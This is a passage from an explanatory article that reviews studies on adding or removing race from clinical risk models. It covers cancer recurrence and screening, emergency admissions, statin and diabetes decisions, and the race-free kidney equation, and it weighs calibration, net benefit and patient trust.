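| Black | 8.3 → 7.0 | 65.0 → 74.9 | 72.5 → 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 12.0 → 9.2 | 70.0 → 75.7 | 65.2 → 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0 → 1.6 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 65.7 → 67.5 | 62.3 |
| All | 7.2 → 7.3 | 68.2 → 69.9 | 65.4 → 64.6 | 59.8 |

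Adding race mostly shifted missed recurrences from other groups to White patients. Based on each group's size and recurrence rate, the race-aware model missed about 10 more recurrences among White patients and 9 or 10 fewer among everyone else. It also selected about 65 more patients whose cancer did not return. Together, these changes were about as harmful as missing 4 more of the roughly 470 recurrences, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The proof that knowing race cannot lower the average benefit does not apply here, because the model estimated some groups' risks from a few dozen recurrences.

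Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, of which calibration is the most convincing. The gap between the best and worst group in missed recurrences narrowed only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, while the gap in false positives widened from 5.6 to 17.8. The gap in AUC also narrowed, but no group's AUC rose. It narrowed mainly because AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76 among Black patients, who had started with the highest value.

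The last column of the table shows that, for Hispanic patients, following up everyone intensively had a higher net benefit than any of the models. If 5% is the right threshold, a hospital would do better for these patients by following up all of them intensively than by using any of these models, with or without race.

Giving race a larger role made the predictions worse. Overall AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.73 both when race could change the weight of every input and when each group had its own model. In the model with race-specific weights, the calibration slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, a sign that the model had fitted chance patterns. That group had only about 60 recurrences, too few to estimate separate weights for age, stage, lymph nodes and the other inputs. Of the four approaches, the separate models had the smallest gap in missed recurrences (1.2 points) and the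 largest gap in false positives (24.1 points), so a developer who checked only one gap could judge them either the fairest or the least fair.

### When an input means less in one group

A race-blind model gives each input the same weight for everybody, which is a mistake if hospitals record that input less accurately for some groups than for others. A doctor may not ask a patient about cancer in the family, or the patient may not know, and the record then shows no family history. If this happens more often to Black patients, a record showing no family history is less reassuring for them than for White patients.

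*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested this argument on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, most of whom had enrolled at community health centres. Sixty-nine per cent were Black. Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often answered that they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), although they were younger.

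A reported family history multiplied the odds of colorectal cancer by 1.74 among White participants and by 0.98, almost no change, among Black participants. The race-blind model used a single multiplier of 1.26 for everyone. The race-aware model included a term for being Black and another that let the multiplier for family history differ by race, which gave 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

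The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risks under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware model. Overall AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. Both values are low, so neither model separates people who will get colorectal cancer from those who won't very well.

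Zink and colleagues attribute the difference in family history largely to under-reporting among Black participants. Under-reporting alone is too weak to explain it. Let $R$ be the number of times by which a true family history raises the risk, and let $q$ be the share of people with no reported history who in fact have one. If everyone who reports a history is right, the ratio that a researcher observes is

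$$\frac{R}{1+q(R-1)}$$

Suppose that $R$ is 1.8 in both groups. If 10% of the Black participants with no reported history had one, the observed ratio would still be 1.67. About half of those participants would need an unreported history for the ratio to fall to 1.29, the upper end of the confidence interval for Black participants. Either many of the reported histories were also wrong, for example because a relative had a different cancer, or family history predicts less in this population for some other reason. Zink and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of coding "don't know" and with education, income and insurance as extra inputs, and family history remained more predictive for White participants. Those checks make some explanations less likely but do not verify the relatives' diagnoses.

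Unreliable family history also explains little of the change in who counts as high-risk. About 94% of Black participants reported no history, so most of the change must come from the higher odds the model gives Black participants in general. If 10% of them had an unreported history, the group's risk would rise by about 8%, far less than the 38% that the model found. Zink and colleagues name screening, access to care and the environment as other likely causes.

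The general argument still holds, and it applies to any input that depends on earlier contact with doctors, such as a list of past diagnoses. If an entry predicts less in one group, a model that includes race can give it less weight for that group. This disadvantages members of the group whose records are accurate. The race-aware model barely raises the predicted risk of a Black man who knows that his father and brother both had colorectal cancer, because reported family history predicted nothing among the other Black participants. A race term cannot help him, but asking every patient about family history more carefully would.

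### Screening for lung and breast cancer

In lung cancer screening, race can affect the same prediction in two opposite ways. The LYFS-CT calculator estimates how many days of life a person who smokes or used to smoke would gain from three annual CT scans. It combines the person's risk of dying of lung cancer with their risk of dying of any cause. The estimated gain rises with the first risk and falls with the second, because a higher overall risk of death leaves fewer years to save. Compared with White people who have the same smoking history and illnesses, Black people have a 48% higher rate of lung cancer death and a 22% higher rate of death from all causes.

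Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, refitted both parts of the calculator without race and checked its predictions against deaths in a national survey. Removing race lowered the ratio of predicted to actual lung cancer deaths from 1.03 to 0.72 among Black people, but barely changed it among White people (from 0.92 to 0.93). White people made up 86% of the trial participants whose records had trained this part of the model, so the average risk across all races was close to theirs.

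They then applied the American College of Chest Physicians guideline, under which a person is eligible if screening would add at least 16.2 days of life. Without race in the model, about 414,000 Black Americans would lose eligibility, a fall of 39%, while about 234,000 Hispanic and 68,000 Asian Americans would become eligible. According to the original model, those who lost eligibility would have gained 18.5 days of life on average from screening, compared with fewer than 14 for those who became eligible.

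Those averages assume that the original model is right, which is the point in question. The evidence that it is right is reasonable for Black people, though the confidence interval around 0.72 reaches 1.00. The evidence is very limited for the other two groups, because the check was based on 31 lung cancer deaths among Hispanic people and 4 among Asian people.

Landy and colleagues also looked for a way to keep race in the cancer prediction without penalising Black people for their shorter life expectancy. Dropping race from the life-expectancy part alone would make 136,000 more Black people eligible, but about 55,000 Hispanic and Asian people would lose their eligibility because the model would no longer account for their longer life expectancy. Landy and colleagues prefer a counterfactual rule. The calculator works out the days gained twice, once with the person's own life expectancy and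 once with that of an otherwise identical White person, and uses the higher figure. This makes 138,000 more Black people eligible without anyone losing eligibility, and the online version of the calculator now applies the rule.

This rule is a compromise between the positions of Manski and Basu in the previous section. It uses race to estimate the risk of cancer but does not let a shorter life expectancy linked to race count against a patient. The Black people it makes eligible would gain 15.5 days on average, slightly under the guideline's minimum, while a White person with the same expected gain stays ineligible. When the team applied the same substitution to the risk of lung cancer death as well, the change made no further Black people eligible, because giving them a White person's cancer risk lowered their expected gain. It instead made about 271,000 Hispanic and Asian people eligible,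 who would gain about 14 days each.

In December 2025, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, covering 931,186 women and 1,870 advanced breast cancers. They removed race from a calculator that helps doctors decide how often a woman needs a mammogram and whether she needs extra imaging. Among women screened every year, the race-blind version predicted 0.61 times the number of advanced cancers that occurred in Black women and 1.28 times the number in Asian women. When the model included race, both ratios were 1.00. A model with a term for each group will produce this result when researchers check it against the records it was fitted to, so the perfect ratios are weak evidence that it would do as well elsewhere, and the race-blind version's errors are more informative.

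The race-aware version had rated 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as being at intermediate or high risk, and the race-blind version had rated 47.5% that way. Among Asian women who developed advanced cancer, removing race raised the share from 6.1% to 16.7%. AUC did not reflect these changes because it depends on how patients are ranked, and removing race lowered Black women's predicted risks but hardly changed their ranking. The overall AUC was 0.682 with race and 0.677 without, and among Black women it was slightly higher without race.

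The race-aware version finds more of these cancers partly by rating 58.5% of Black women as high-risk, compared with 24.1% without race. At the rate in the data, about 50 of every 10,000 Black women who have annual mammograms for six years will develop advanced cancer. The race-aware version would rate about 14 more of these 50 as high-risk, along with roughly 3,400 more women who will not develop it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much extra imaging helps and how much harm the false alarms do, including biopsies of healthy tissue. Kerlikowske and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but do not put a value on it.

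The breast cancer study shows, on far more data than the colorectal and lung cancer studies, that a race-blind model can underestimate Black patients' risk, though it is not a repeat of either study.

### Replacing race with better data

Better inputs could make race unnecessary in prediction models. In 2022 a team led by Matthew Segar of the Texas Heart Institute published models that predict deaths in hospital from heart failure, trained on 123,634 patients. Ambarish Pandey, the senior researcher, told The Hospitalist that the team wanted to move away from scores that, like the American Heart Association's, assign Black patients a lower risk. The team used a machine-learning method that can detect complicated patterns, and added data about each patient's postal district, such as income, unemployment and the share of adults who had not finished high school.

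In patients whose data were not used to train the models, the models' AUC was 0.81 for Black patients and 0.82 for others. The association's score had an AUC of 0.69 in both groups. In a larger set of 553,506 patients, many with incomplete records, the models' AUC fell to 0.74 for Black patients and 0.75 for others. Two editors of *JAMA Cardiology*, which published the work, wrote that combining medical and social data with machine learning "obviates race and ethnicity in risk prediction".

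Most of the improvement is not evidence about race, because the new models also differed from the old score in their method and other inputs. It is more relevant that separate models for Black and non-Black patients performed no better than a single model for everyone. This supports the editors' position for this outcome and this rich set of inputs. Adding social data on postal districts improved predictions for Black patients but not for others. Five of these social measures were among the 20 most important predictors for Black patients, but only one, the share of residents over 65, was among the top 20 for everyone else. American neighbourhoods are often segregated, so these measures may partly act as proxies for race, which weakens the claim that the model no longer uses race.

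A simpler substitution worked for urinary infections in small children. Doctors use the UTICalc calculator to decide whether a feverish child under two needs an uncomfortable catheter to collect urine. Its first version, from 2018, included whether the child was Black as an input. In 2022 its developers replaced that input with two others: earlier urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version detected about 96% of infections, compared with 95% before, and correctly ruled out infection in about 35% of children without one, as the old version had. The gap in detection rates between Black children and others narrowed.

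This is good evidence that the calculator does not need race, but it does not show that dropping race alone was harmless, because the two new questions may have made up for any loss of accuracy. To separate the effects, the developers would have to compare versions with and without race that both include the new questions.

### Emergency admissions

Adding race had a very different effect on a model of emergency admissions. Aidan Licoppe of McGill University and colleagues published *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* in August 2026. They used data from 376,211 visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. A small neural network predicted whether doctors would admit each patient, using the information available on arrival, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, the nurse's rating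 of urgency and the patient's main complaint.

A neural network begins with random weights, so two networks trained on the same records give slightly different predictions. Licoppe and colleagues therefore started the versions with and without race from the same weights, showed them the patients in the same order, and repeated the training 50 times. On average, adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. (The paper's abstract gives 3.2, −1.5 and −3.0, which come from a second analysis that made all racial groups the same size by duplicating patients from the smaller ones.) When the team shuffled the race labels among patients, the shifts nearly disappeared, so the race field was responsible for them.

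Adding race to the model left accuracy at 76.8%, but the share of admitted patients the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients. Among White patients it rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.4%. Accuracy did not reflect these changes because it counts missed admissions and wrongly predicted admissions equally. In the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions of Black patients but wrongly predicted admission for about 775 fewer.

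Here, as in the study of colorectal cancer recurrence, the race term lowered predictions for the groups in which the recorded outcome was less common, and the model then missed more cases in those groups. In the recurrence study, those were White patients. In Boston, doctors admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients, so the race term lowered predictions for Black and Hispanic patients.

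The labels in the two studies measure different things. Khor and colleagues predicted whether a tumour returned, which is a fact about the patient's body, although they inferred it from diagnosis codes and patterns of care that can contain mistakes. Admission depends on a doctor's decision, and sometimes on a patient who insists on staying or refuses to. If doctors in Boston admitted Black patients less often than equally sick White patients, the label was biased, and adding race led the model to reproduce that difference.

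The study cannot establish whether that happened. Its inputs leave out most of what a doctor learns after the patient arrives, including blood tests, scans and often the medical history. White patients may have had more chronic illness than their age and pulse revealed. Patients without a family doctor may come to an emergency department with complaints that do not require admission. Either would produce a lower admission rate without any unfairness by doctors. Licoppe and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal, and note that their data came from only one hospital and that some patients appeared in both the training and the test data.

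Licoppe and colleagues studied only the admission decision. A useful next step would be to follow the patients whom doctors sent home. If the Black patients among them returned or died within days more often than the White patients with the same predicted chance of admission, doctors had probably admitted too few Black patients.

The right label also depends on how the prediction will be used. A hospital estimating how many beds it will need tonight should predict doctors' actual admission decisions, even though those decisions reflect their prejudices. But the same model could reinforce those prejudices if the hospital shows its predictions to doctors as advice on whom to admit.

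Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) describes an analysis of about 340,000 visits to one children's emergency department between 2019 and 2025. The researchers point out that a lower overall admission rate for Black patients reveals little about its cause. Prejudice, where it exists, is unlikely to affect all patients equally and may be confined to certain conditions or backgrounds. Admission can also depend on an earlier decision, such as whether a doctor ordered a particular test. If doctors order fewer tests for Black children, they will find fewer reasons to admit them, even if they treat every test result the same way. A race term in an admission model combines these causes into one number.

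Another approach is to correct the model's predictions after or during training, and Lett and colleagues (2025) tried it for combinations of race and gender in emergency admissions. Correcting for race and gender separately can leave large errors. Suppose a model gives everyone a 30% chance of admission, and the four groups below are equally large:

| | Women admitted (%) | Men admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
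| Black patients | 24 | 36 |
| White patients | 36 | 24 |

The model is right on average for Black patients, White patients, women and men, but wrong by 6 points for every patient. Only checking combinations of race and gender reveals this error. According to Licoppe and colleagues, calibration error fell in this line of work when the correction took account of race and of such combined groups, but researchers did not examine what the remaining differences meant for admissions.

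Such corrections bring predictions closer to the recorded admissions, so they inherit any bias in that label. Using more combinations also makes the groups smaller, which risks fitting chance differences, as with the separate models for colorectal cancer.

### From predictions to care

In all of these comparisons, the researchers applied their models to old records. The patients' doctors had not seen either version's predictions, so the predictions did not affect anyone's care. In the colorectal study, a "missed recurrence" means that cancer returned in a patient whose predicted risk was below 5%. The model did not reduce that patient's testing, and doctors may well have found the recurrence early.

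In practice, a doctor might order intensive follow-up for a patient with a predicted risk of 4% because the tumour looked aggressive. A woman whom the breast cancer calculator rates as high-risk might not be able to afford extra imaging, or the imaging might find her cancer no earlier than her next mammogram would have. Even the days of life in the lung cancer study are calculated by assuming that screening reduces lung cancer deaths in every group by 20.4%, the figure from one large trial.

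Old records also reflect the care patients received at the time. If a new model directs more follow-up to Hispanic patients, doctors may detect more of their recurrences, and later records will show a higher recurrence rate for reasons unrelated to the disease. A hospital that refits the model to those records could mistake this for a rise in risk.

To observe an effect on health, researchers would have to randomly assign clinics to use the model with or without race, then compare their patients' outcomes. The trial would need to be very large because the two versions give most patients the same recommendation. In the colorectal study, including race changed whether the model caught a recurrence in roughly 20 of 4,230 patients.

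## How many decisions change, and how much patients gain

A more accurate prediction helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) examined how often that happens for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They compared race-aware and race-blind versions of three calculators that US guidelines recommend, and estimated how much each changed recommendation would benefit the patient.

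For heart disease and breast cancer, the researchers used the 2011 to 2018 rounds of NHANES, a national health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The heart sample was people aged 40 to 79 who had never had a heart attack or stroke and had never taken statins, which lower cholesterol. The breast cancer calculator needs the number of close relatives with the disease, which the survey doesn't record, so they drew a number at random for each woman, using national rates for her racial group. For lung cancer, they used about 54,000 participants in a screening trial. About 90% of them were White, so the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population by age, sex and race.

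All three calculators use race, and the data were not good enough to train new versions without it. A race-blind risk is a weighted average of race-aware risks, so the researchers calculated that average instead. For each person in the lung cancer trial, they ran the calculator four times, changing only the race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They then averaged the results, weighting each by the estimated chance that someone with that person's other characteristics is of that race.

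They valued the decisions on the same scale as the earlier worked examples. Treating a patient who has the disease counts as a benefit of 1, and a fixed amount is subtracted for every treatment to account for money, side effects and time off work. They assumed that guidelines set the threshold at the break-even risk, so treatment is worth the patient's risk minus the threshold. With the statin threshold of 7.5%, a statin is worth 0.025 to a person with a 10% risk and −0.025 to a person with a 5% risk.

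### Large errors, few changed recommendations

The race-blind risks were badly miscalibrated when measured against the race-aware ones. They understated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overstated the risk of lung cancer for Hispanic people and of both cancers for Asian people. White people's risks hardly changed. Yet nearly everyone got the same recommendation from both sets of risks. Figures in the last three rows of the table are per 10,000 people, except for the percentages.

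| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Threshold | 7.5% over 10 years | 1.67% over 5 years | 2% over 5 years |
| Same recommendation with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-blind version | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from adding race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Gain as a share of that net benefit | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

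A gain of 2.0 per 10,000 equals the benefit of giving statins to two more people who are going to develop heart disease, with no harm to anyone. The largest gains went to Black people for heart disease, Asian women for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer, but no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any calculator.

The gains are small partly because few people have risks near the threshold and a different recommendation makes little difference to those who do. For heart disease, about 200 people in 10,000 got a different recommendation and together gained 2.0, or 0.01 each. Their risks were therefore, on average, only about one percentage point away from the 7.5% threshold, where a statin has almost no net benefit on this scale.

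As a model's error grows, more people are affected and each loses more on average, so the two effects multiply. Suppose a race-blind model understates a group's risk by 1 point, and 300 of every 10,000 members fall into each one-point band of predicted risk around the 7.5% threshold. The 300 with predictions between 6.5% and 7.5% miss out on statins. Their real risks are between 7.5% and 8.5%, so they lose 0.005 each on average, or 1.5 in total. If the model understates risk by 2 points, 600 people miss out and lose 0.01 each on average, or 6 in total. Doubling the error quadruples the harm, so moderate errors do very little harm.

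### Diabetes screening

The same team had earlier found this pattern in models trained directly, without averaging. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used data on about 18,000 adults from the same national survey to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, once with race and ethnicity and once without. Among Asian Americans whose risk the race-blind model estimated at 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White Americans whose risk it estimated at 2%, slightly under 1.5% had diabetes. Adding ten other inputs, including waist size, family history, income and insurance, did not remove the errors.

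The researchers assumed that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening test, which puts the break-even risk at about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that guidelines imply. If screening costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race is worth about $1.50 per person.

| Group | Same recommendation | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
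| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

White people gained because fewer of them had unnecessary tests. Measured in the same units as the heart and cancer study, the overall gain is about 2 per 10,000, the same as for heart disease, and the gain for Asian Americans is 11 per 10,000. Coots and colleagues later estimated that using race increases the overall benefit of screening by 0.2%.

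The average gain across a whole group understates the gain for the people whose recommendation changes. Among Asian Americans, the recommendation changes for 16% of the group, so each of those people gains about $48 on average. That is modest but not negligible, at nearly half the cost of the test.

### When treatment is scarce

The argument so far assumes that patients at the threshold have nothing to gain or lose by being treated. A hospital with too few beds, drugs or organs has to set its threshold by supply instead, and many people below it would benefit from treatment.

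Suppose that only people with a heart risk above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, could get statins. A statin is worth 0.045 to someone at that threshold, because their risk is 4.5 points above the break-even risk, which is still 7.5%. If a race-blind model again understates a group's risk by 1 point, 300 people whose real risks are between 12% and 13% miss out on statins, and each loses about 0.05. The total loss is 15, ten times as much as at the ordinary threshold, although the model's error is the same.

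In this scenario, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients gain from the race-blind model. For diabetes, they consider a budget that covers screening for only the riskiest half of Americans, those with a risk above about 6%. The gains from using race again grow about tenfold for racial minorities. For breast cancer, however, race adds little even when resources are scarce.

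Much of the gain for Black patients is offset by losses to other patients. If the supply of statins is fixed, a dose that goes to a Black patient with a 13% risk may come from a White patient with an 11% risk. The Black patient gains 0.055 and the White patient loses 0.035, so the population gains only 0.02. The swap is still worthwhile if the aim is to maximize total benefit, but the figure of 80 does not measure the gain to society.

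A race term can therefore help a high-risk group most when treatment is rationed, but it can then also take treatment away from someone who would benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states developed race-aware rules for allocating scarce medicines. A race term does not always favour the group in worse health, however. The old kidney equation lowered Black patients' priority for transplants.

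### How far the assumptions hold

The heart and cancer study assumes the race-aware calculators are correct. If they are, adding race can never reduce the benefit of an ordinary treatment decision, so the study could not have found that race makes a model worse. Real data can show this, as in the colorectal cancer study, where adding race slightly reduced net benefit. The heart and cancer researchers accept that race-aware models may do harm if the difference between groups comes from biased labels. They also note that a race-blind model trained from scratch could use substitutes for race, such as social data, and might be better calibrated than the averages they used.

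The heart equation has separate versions only for Black and White people, and guidelines allow doctors to use the White version for everyone else. The study therefore measures the value of distinguishing Black patients from all others, and its results don't show whether Asian or Hispanic patients need a different estimate.

That equation also overstates risk in every racial group, as Coots and colleagues acknowledge. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) reports that PREVENT, the race-free equation that replaced it, gives estimates about 40 to 50% lower. A person at the old threshold of 7.5% would have a risk of about 4% under PREVENT. The guide also reports that in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at risks of about 3% and above. If so, people at the old threshold were not indifferent to taking a statin, and it was worth about 0.01 to each of them,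 as much as the study's average gain for a changed recommendation.

If the treatment threshold is above the true break-even point, some patients below it miss out on statins that would help them. Black patients whom a race-blind model wrongly places below the threshold therefore lose more than the study estimates. But patients in other groups who lose their statins because of a race-aware model may also be worse off, though the study counts them as better off. The net effect on the population could be positive or negative.

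US guidelines have since changed the thresholds. Khan and Eaton write in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors may now consider statins from a ten-year PREVENT risk of 3%, should start them at 5%, and should use high doses from 10%. The study used a single cut-off, and its researchers warn that using several would probably change more patients' treatment.

Changing the risk threshold can affect more statin recommendations than adding or removing race. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated that with the new equation, lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% adds about 7.4 million adults to those who take statins or qualify for them. That is 4% of the 180 million adults they analyzed. In the earlier study, the recommendation depended on race for 2% of adults, though the two studies covered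 somewhat different populations.

The assumption that everyone benefits equally from treatment is also doubtful. The researchers tested it for age and found that the race-aware and race-blind versions correctly selected people of nearly the same ages, so giving more weight to younger patients would hardly change the results. Differences in benefit by race are harder to dismiss, because Black women in the United States have a 40% higher death rate from breast cancer than White women, even though they get it less often. If preventing a case were worth 40% more for Black women, their break-even risk would fall from 1.67% to about 1.2%. A race-aware calculator with the usual threshold would not account for this, and could even make matters worse by lowering Black women's predicted risk. Using race to set the threshold as well would fix the problem and make race more valuable than the study suggests.

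Anderson and colleagues criticise net benefit as a measure because it adds up gains and losses, so it cannot represent a patient who would accept a worse average result to avoid a very bad one. They built a full decision tree for feverish children that covers the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and a 10% chance that the infection resists the drugs. They then compared the original UTICalc calculator with its race-free replacement.

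The catheter recommendation changed for 77 of 292 children (26%). Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one, while among the other children 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Yet the expected value of the outcomes (higher is better) barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. This agrees with the finding that changed decisions can bring little benefit, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviation of the difference was 0.0013, more than twice the difference. Outcomes in the decision tree are also valued by what insurers or families pay, which leaves out a child's pain except where it adds to those costs.

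### Small gains, many patients and mistrust

Small average gains can add up. Over 100 million adults, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is worth as much as giving statins, with no downside, to 20,000 more people who are going to develop heart disease. This would prevent fewer than 20,000 heart attacks, because statins prevent only some of them. Over the same number of adults, the gain of $1.50 per person from diabetes screening comes to $150 million.

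Multiplying by the number of patients increases the drawbacks of using race as well as the gains, so the two need to be compared for each patient. If being asked about race for a diabetes calculator bothers people as much as losing $1.50 would, the gain disappears whether the country has a million adults or 100 million.

Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) gives a doctor's account of that drawback. At the end of a half-hour visit planned around the patient's concerns, the heart calculator required an answer to "Black, White, or other?", and the doctor had to guess or ask. The doctor feared that asking would undo what the visit had accomplished.

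Manski attributes patients' fears to the country's racial history and to worries that doctors will misuse the data, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let those fears stop efforts to improve predictions. Coots and colleagues are more willing to leave race out of the models, concluding that the clinical benefits may not justify including it if doing so reduces trust in medicine. They do not estimate how much trust would be lost.

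By their figures, a small amount of mistrust could cancel the gain from using race. Suppose that some patients avoid the heart calculator altogether because it uses race, and that they are typical of its users. The race-blind version is worth 388 per 10,000 and race adds 2.0, so the gain disappears if about 1 patient in 195 stays away. For diabetes screening, it disappears at about 1 in 500. Under the hypothetical limit on statins, the gain for Black patients would disappear only if about 1 in 8 of them stayed away.

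The burden of asking about race also depends on why the clinic asks. Using race in a calculator may add little if the hospital already records it at registration to audit its care, because much of the awkwardness has already happened. A clinic that asks only because the calculator requires it creates the whole burden for a gain of about 2 in 10,000.

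## Equations already changed: kidney, lung and heart

The studies described so far applied models to old records, but doctors have also replaced three standard equations in practice with versions that do not use race. The new equations for kidney function, lung function and heart risk date from 2021, 2022 and 2023 respectively, and the kidney equation has already affected who receives a donor kidney.

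### The kidney equation and the transplant list

Kidney function is measured as the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for an adult of standard size. Measuring this rate directly requires giving the patient a substance and timing how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The 2009 version of the standard equation combined creatinine with age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers added this factor because Black participants in research studies had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate.

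According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney once their estimate falls to about 20. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives a value of 18, which is low enough to qualify. If he is Black, the multiplication raises it to 20.9, and he does not qualify until his value before the multiplication falls to about 17.3. If that value falls by 2 millilitres per minute a year, he starts to accumulate waiting time about 16 months later than a White man with identical blood tests.

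*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) looked for this delay in 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. Without the race factor, their estimated kidney function fell below the limit of 20 sooner. The study also found that the usual estimates agreed poorly with directly measured kidney function, so a patient can be on the wrong side of the limit for reasons unrelated to race.

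The 2021 equation, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets out in full, has no race term:

$$\text{eGFR}=142\times\min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha}\times\max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.2}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}\times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

Here $S$ is the creatinine level, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The man in the example has 4.1 times the reference level of 0.9, so his estimate is 142 × 4.11<sup>−1.2</sup> × 0.9938<sup>50</sup>, or 19.1. He now qualifies if he is Black and still qualifies if he is White. If he is White, his estimate has risen from 18, so he would have reached the limit slightly later than under the old equation.

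### Dropping the factor and refitting the equation

Some hospitals removed race from the 2009 equation by dropping the race multiplier. The developers of the 2021 equation instead refitted all the weights to the original data without race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on 4,050 people whose filtration rate had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute.

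| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race factor left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Removing race more than doubled the gap in error between Black patients and everyone else. Refitting moved about half of the error from Black patients to everyone else but did not narrow the gap. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by varying the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting from 0 to 100%. The error in each group changed, but the gap between the groups did not. This is the averaging described in the section on theory, in which the split of the error between groups depends on their shares of the data.

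The 2021 equation is about as inaccurate as the old one for Black patients, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate than the old one for other patients. Most of these errors are small compared with the estimates' general imprecision, since with every version at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value. It is also uncertain which group's filtration the old equation misestimated. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how laboratories had measured filtration, the old equation's estimates became accurate for Black patients and too low for others, with the same gap between the groups.

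These results provide little evidence about patients near the transplant limit, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured rate below 30. The equations multiply their terms, so the differences between their estimates shrink as kidney function falls. For the man in the example, the old and new estimates differ by less than 2.

Outside the United States, the case for the old factor was much weaker. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* found 11 studies that compared the 2009 equation's systematic error in Black adults with and without the race factor. Leaving the factor out reduced the error in 10. The exception was an American study that reused the equation's development data. A factor estimated from Black Americans in a few research studies evidently did not fit Black people in other countries, although the equation applied it to anyone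 recorded as Black.

A blood test for cystatin C could resolve much of the dispute. The kidneys clear this protein as they do creatinine, but its level depends much less on whatever makes creatinine levels differ between racial groups. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Hsu and colleagues also found that leaving out race made creatinine estimates worse but made no difference to cystatin C estimates. However, the cystatin C test costs more, and many laboratories do not offer it.

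The more accurate equation may not produce the most equal access to transplants. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that a racial difference in waiting time before dialysis remained with the combined equation but not with the new creatinine equation. Other research suggests that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients, which leaves them less time on the list before their kidneys fail. An equation that underestimates their kidney function starts their waiting time earlier, which may offset the faster progression. A hospital could compensate for faster progression openly by changing the limit, without relying on an error in the estimate.

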